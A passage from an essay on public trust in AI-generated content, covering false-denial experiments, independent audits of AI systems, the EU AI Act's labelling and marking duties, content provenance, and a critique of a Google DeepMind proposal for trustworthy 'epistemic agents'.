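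In *The Authenticity Challenge*, De Vreese and Mattis (2026) share Simon's worry that generated media can reduce people's trust in journalism, but their essay does not measure this effect. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the narrower question of whether false denials work. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read how politicians might respond to reports of real scandals. Politicians who called the report misinformation gained support, even beyond their own party. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not lower people's trust in the media in general. However, the experiments predate today's video generators. If people now find it easier to believe that a video is fake, false denials may work better against video than they did in the experiments.

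Anyone who recommends distrust of AI should worry about this, because a public that doubts every recording helps the minister. Paaßen and colleagues can best reply by again asking what the doubter trusts. A viewer who dismisses the recording must rely on something else, in this case the word of the man in it. If she distrusts him too and suspends judgement, he may still get what he wanted. She needs to find out where the recording came from, and few viewers can do that alone.

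### Auditors

If distrust is to be somebody's job, as Luhmann suggested, an outside auditor of AI systems has a great advantage over a user because she can compare many cases. Paaßen and colleagues point out that discrimination by AI has a central cause but people feel its effects individually. A customer sees only her own premium, but an auditor could send the insurer's program 1,000 pairs of invented customers who differ only in postcode and check whether their scores differ. She could also ask a chatbot about paracetamol 1,000 times and count how often it recommends the brand whose maker pays the developer. She can also employ pharmacists to recognise errors that most users would miss.

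The auditor can certify only an error rate. Suppose pharmacists check 1,000 randomly chosen answers about medicines and find 20 wrong, so the auditor reports an error rate of about 2%. If the woman asks 50 such questions in a year, and they are as hard as those in the sample, she has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, even though the certificate is accurate.

Like a benchmark score, the rate holds only for the version and the kind of questions that the auditor tested. If the developer pays her, chooses the questions or knows them in advance, the rate may not hold even for those. She can test whether the insurer's score treats postcodes equally, but testing can't settle whether an insurer should price people's future illnesses at all.

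In the EU, some outside checks on the insurer have not yet taken effect. According to Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters*, certain kinds of life and health insurance underwriting count as high-risk under the AI Act, so they require technical documentation, human oversight and an assessment of whether the system complies with the rules. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

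### Marks and labels

The Omnibus left most of the Act's transparency duties in place. Article 50 divides these duties between providers, who offer AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them.

| Duty | Who | Main limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | provider | not where it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content so that machines can detect it | provider | as far as technically feasible | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
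| Disclose deepfakes | deployer | lighter for evident art and satire | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose generated text on matters of public interest | deployer | not after human review or editorial control | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people about emotion recognition | deployer | some exceptions for policing | 2 August 2026 |

According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the later date for marking applies to systems that were on the market before 2 August. An older system can therefore still lawfully produce unmarked content in October 2026. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* puts the maximum fine for breaking these rules at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

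The first duty would help someone who thinks he is writing to a human psychotherapist, the first form of deception Simon lists, but not someone who knowingly opens a chatbot. The last duty would probably cover a virtual shop assistant that estimates a customer's emotions from her pupils.

The duty to label text may change what a label means. Text that a human has reviewed is exempt, so if publishers label only what they must, readers will usually be right to assume that no human supervised a labelled text, as readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments apparently did. That assumption will often be wrong if cautious publishers label everything. The duty doesn't apply to JT's email, since JT wasn't informing the public.

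A mark in the content can carry more information than a label. One kind is a watermark, a pattern that the generator hides in its output and a detector can find. Another is a signed record. For example, a newspaper can compute a code from a photograph and a secret key, and anyone can then use the newspaper's public key to check that the photograph hasn't changed since it was signed. The minister's claim that somebody altered the recording becomes much harder to believe if the camera signed it when it was made and the signature is still valid. But an old phone without such a system leaves no signature, and people who had learned to expect one might dismiss genuine footage that lacks it.

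Marks don't show whether content is true. As Marchal, Chan and colleagues point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), people can mislead with an unaltered photograph shown out of context, while someone who uses AI to remove a picture's background may mislead nobody. Current detectors also can't recognise generated content that carries no mark.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the transparency rules for systems whose provider also makes the underlying model and for those built into the largest platforms. National authorities handle most of the rest. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also opened a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers. These may matter as much as the labels, because someone who is suspicious of a system but has to keep using it can at least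 report it to people with the power to investigate, and many similar complaints can reveal problems that a single complaint could not.

### A plan from inside a developer

Marchal and colleagues propose the most extensive plan for institutions of this kind. They work for Google DeepMind and Google Research, and Google sells AI systems, so their employer benefits if people come to see such systems as trustworthy. This doesn't justify dismissing the plan, but it is a reason to examine which questions the plan leaves out.

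They write about "epistemic agents", AI systems that pursue questions on their own and change what others can know, for example by running experiments, reporting news or reorganising archives. They want these agents to have three properties:

- competence, which experts would test in each field before wide release, and which would include keeping up as facts change
- falsifiability, meaning that an agent explains how it reached a conclusion and states what would prove it wrong
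- virtuous behaviour, such as truthfulness and honesty about the limits of its knowledge, whatever does or doesn't go on inside it

They would build an infrastructure around the agents. Each agent would carry a secure credential naming its owner and model version. Signed provenance chains would record who made a piece of content and what they used to make it, and agents would log what they asked each other and which sources they used.

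The benefit of a provenance chain is easiest to see when several sources agree. In one of their scenarios, an agent gathering opinions about the market mistakes a fictional story about a company's collapse for news, and other systems pick up its report and repeat it. A reader who cross-checks may then find five reports that all trace back to the same story. A provenance chain could show her this shared origin, whereas five signatures would only confirm who published each report.

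Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to keep some sources out of such loops. These would be protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked, and libraries, universities and similar bodies would maintain them. This is plausible for drug interactions, since regulators already keep much of the material. In history or politics, somebody has to decide what to include, and people who already distrust universities won't accept a collection just because a university maintains it.

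Marchal and colleagues acknowledge the plan's weaknesses. An agent's explanation, like a chatbot's, may not match how it reached its conclusion, and records of who wrote what could be used for surveillance. The nurse who uses a chatbot to correct her grammar might reasonably not want her name attached to every draft.

Marchal and colleagues also want the public to set limits on how much error is acceptable before a system may act on its own in medicine or law, and they want developers to log significant updates and retract false outputs openly. These demands would burden developers, and the paper suggests that rules made by developers alone may lack legitimacy. But a research paper doesn't bind the company that employs its authors. Marchal and colleagues say that the future they describe depends on how much autonomy people grant these agents, but most of their plan is about making the agents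 fit for their roles. They give much less attention to whether people want the machine in that role at all, which is the question Paaßen and colleagues would ask first.

If all of this existed, the woman could know that a chatbot's answers about medicines are 98% accurate, that this answer came from the version the auditors tested, and that it draws on the regulator's page. She would still have to notice whether her question resembles the ones the auditors asked. And if she has weak kidneys, the answer wouldn't account for them unless she had mentioned them, which she might not want to do if her insurer runs the chatbot.
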